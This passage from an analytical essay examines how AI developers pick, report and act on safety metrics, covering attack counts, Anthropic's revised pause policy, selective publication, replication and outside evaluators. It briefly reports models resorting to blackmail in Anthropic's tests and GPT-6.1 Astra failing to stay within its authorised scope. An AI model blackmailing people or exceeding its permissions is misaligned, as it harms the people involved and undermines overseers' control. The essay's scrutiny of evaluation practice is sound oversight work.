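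Both results could be correct. The institute counted completed attacks, so a more capable model would score worse even if it were no more inclined to attack. It also tested an earlier version of Astra, in different situations. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's metric would think the problem was solved. We can conclude that a developer's own test is weak evidence when an independent test suggests the opposite, but not that OpenAI designed its test to produce a zero.

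### Which threshold triggers action

A company can also change how it responds to a score without changing the score itself. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will handle increasingly dangerous models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) report that a new version, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

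Under the new policy, identical test results can lead to different actions depending on how well a rival is doing. Competition makes a false alarm worse, which raises the threshold in the rule from the previous section. Suppose that a missed danger is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary pause, so the company should pause once the probability of danger exceeds 1%. If a close rival makes an unnecessary pause five times as bad, the threshold rises to 5/(5 + 99), or about 4.8%.

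Whether this is legitimate depends on whose losses count. If Anthropic loses customers to a rival, the rival gains what Anthropic loses, so most of that loss is not a loss to society as a whole. A defender of the change could answer that a less careful company would then lead, which would harm everyone. This is a serious argument, but every company can make it about its competitors, and if they all act on it, none of them will pause.

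The change doesn't fit Wilholt's definition of bias, because Anthropic made it openly, AI developers share no standard for when to pause, and no measurement became less accurate. But it is more than an opportunity, because competition now explicitly affects what the company does about a given danger. Outsiders can at least see the change and object to it, which they could not have done if the company had quietly chosen an easier test.

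### What developers contribute

Some metrics from developers still deserve attention despite these cases, because developers have access that outsiders lack. The blackmail experiments described earlier, for example, involved retraining Claude many times and comparing the results, which hardly anyone outside Anthropic could have done.

Developers also publish results that make them look bad. Anthropic reported that its own models were among those that resorted to blackmail in its tests, and OpenAI published Sol's 48%, though next to a much better figure for the successor it was launching. Sometimes developers also act on bad results against their commercial interests. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in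 internal tests.

AI companies sometimes abandon flawed benchmarks. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a capability metric for programming on which companies had competed for years. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that some models had seen the problems in training, and that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems OpenAI audited had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. These faults were real and anyone could check them, though a leading company may also lose little by retiring a benchmark on which everyone now does well.

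Cost and speed are also fair reasons for choosing a metric, and independent researchers face the same limits. Singh and colleagues entered only two identical copies of a model in their Arena experiment because more copies would have taken up more volunteers' time. A shortcut becomes suspicious when a company takes it only if it improves the score, or keeps using it after someone offers a more accurate method that costs no more.

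### Disclosure, advance commitments and replication

Disclosing interests is the easiest check. It lets readers look harder at the choices that a sponsor could have influenced, and it would have let the FrontierMath contributors decide whether to take part knowing who funded it. But readers can't tell from a disclosure how far to adjust a score. For example, a reader who knows that OpenAI funded FrontierMath still can't tell whether o3's score of 25% should have been 15%.

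Fixing the metrics in advance does more, because it removes the chance to choose among results. Suppose (the figures are invented) that each of three safety metrics gives a good result for 80% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones, independently of the others. A reader thinks that a system is as likely to be safe as unsafe. If the company named one metric beforehand and the result is good, the probability that the system is safe rises to

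0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 80%

If the company runs all three and publishes only the best result, a safe system will have something good to report with a probability of 1 − 0.2³, or 99%. An unsafe system will have something good to report with a probability of 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. The probability that the system is safe is then only

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.49) ≈ 67%

A published score is worth much less if the company chose it after seeing three results, even though the score is just as accurate. Publishing all three results would address this at least as well as naming one in advance, and would still let the company add a useful test later. Singh and colleagues recommend this approach for Chatbot Arena. They want every score to be public and permanent, and companies to be limited to perhaps three private versions at a time. LMArena's provisional labels would deal with lucky scores but would leave the other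 versions' results unpublished.

A company that commits to a test in advance can still choose an easy one, so someone else has to check whether the test measures what it should and whether the result is reliable.

This kind of checking seems to be rare. Navaie examined ten papers on AI safety and alignment and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. Ten papers are very few, and the 95% interval runs from 0% to 27.8%. When the observed count is zero, the upper end of the interval he uses is

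*z*² / (*n* + *z*²) = 3.84 / (10 + 3.84) ≈ 27.8%

where *n* is the number of papers and *z* is 1.96, the usual value for 95%. The papers also had only one coder, Navaie himself, who proposes a code of conduct to fix the problem and so has an interest of his own in finding it. He calls the study a pilot and is preparing a larger one with a second coder. The count would also miss any replication that appeared after the paper it checked. Still, the finding fits the earlier observation that few AI benchmarks have been validated.

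Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations openly, but only four reported worst-case or adversarial results and only one met his standard for transparency. Admitting in general terms that a metric has limits is much easier for a researcher than letting someone else test it.

Navaie's code includes four levels of disclosure, a sensible attempt to balance openness against trade secrets and the danger of publishing harmful details. A company may have good reason to hide the exact prompts that draw out weapon instructions, but that doesn't justify hiding how many prompts it used or how many versions it tested. Navaie also recognises that a laboratory may be at a disadvantage if it is the only one to adopt strict rules. A company that publishes all its results will look worse than one that publishes only its best, at least to readers who don't know that the second company left results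 out. Voluntary disclosure is therefore likely to work better if the main companies adopt it together.

### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

Two proposals from September 2026 are meant to get AI companies to act together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for others. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to match the commitment.

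Evaluators inside a company could see which tests it ran but didn't publish, the information outsiders most often lack. They could also rerun a test with a different harness or judge. But access alone doesn't make them independent, because an evaluator who needs the company's permission to stay has a reason to avoid embarrassing it. If evaluators can't publish, their presence may reassure the public, but they can't warn it about problems they find. Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment show how a company can limit what evaluators publish. Evaluators would be a stronger check on the company if someone else paid them and if they could publish a list of every test they had seen, even without the sensitive details.

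The second proposal is the White House accord that President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed on 29 September. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that breaks its promises risks only its reputation and perhaps the government's goodwill.

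If the auditors check only whether a company followed its own controls, a company that chose a lenient metric and applied it honestly would pass. The auditors would catch the bias that Wilholt describes, in which someone breaks a standard to get a preferred result. But they would miss Ohnesorge's structural bias unless they could also question the standard, by asking why the company chose that metric and what a stricter one would have shown.
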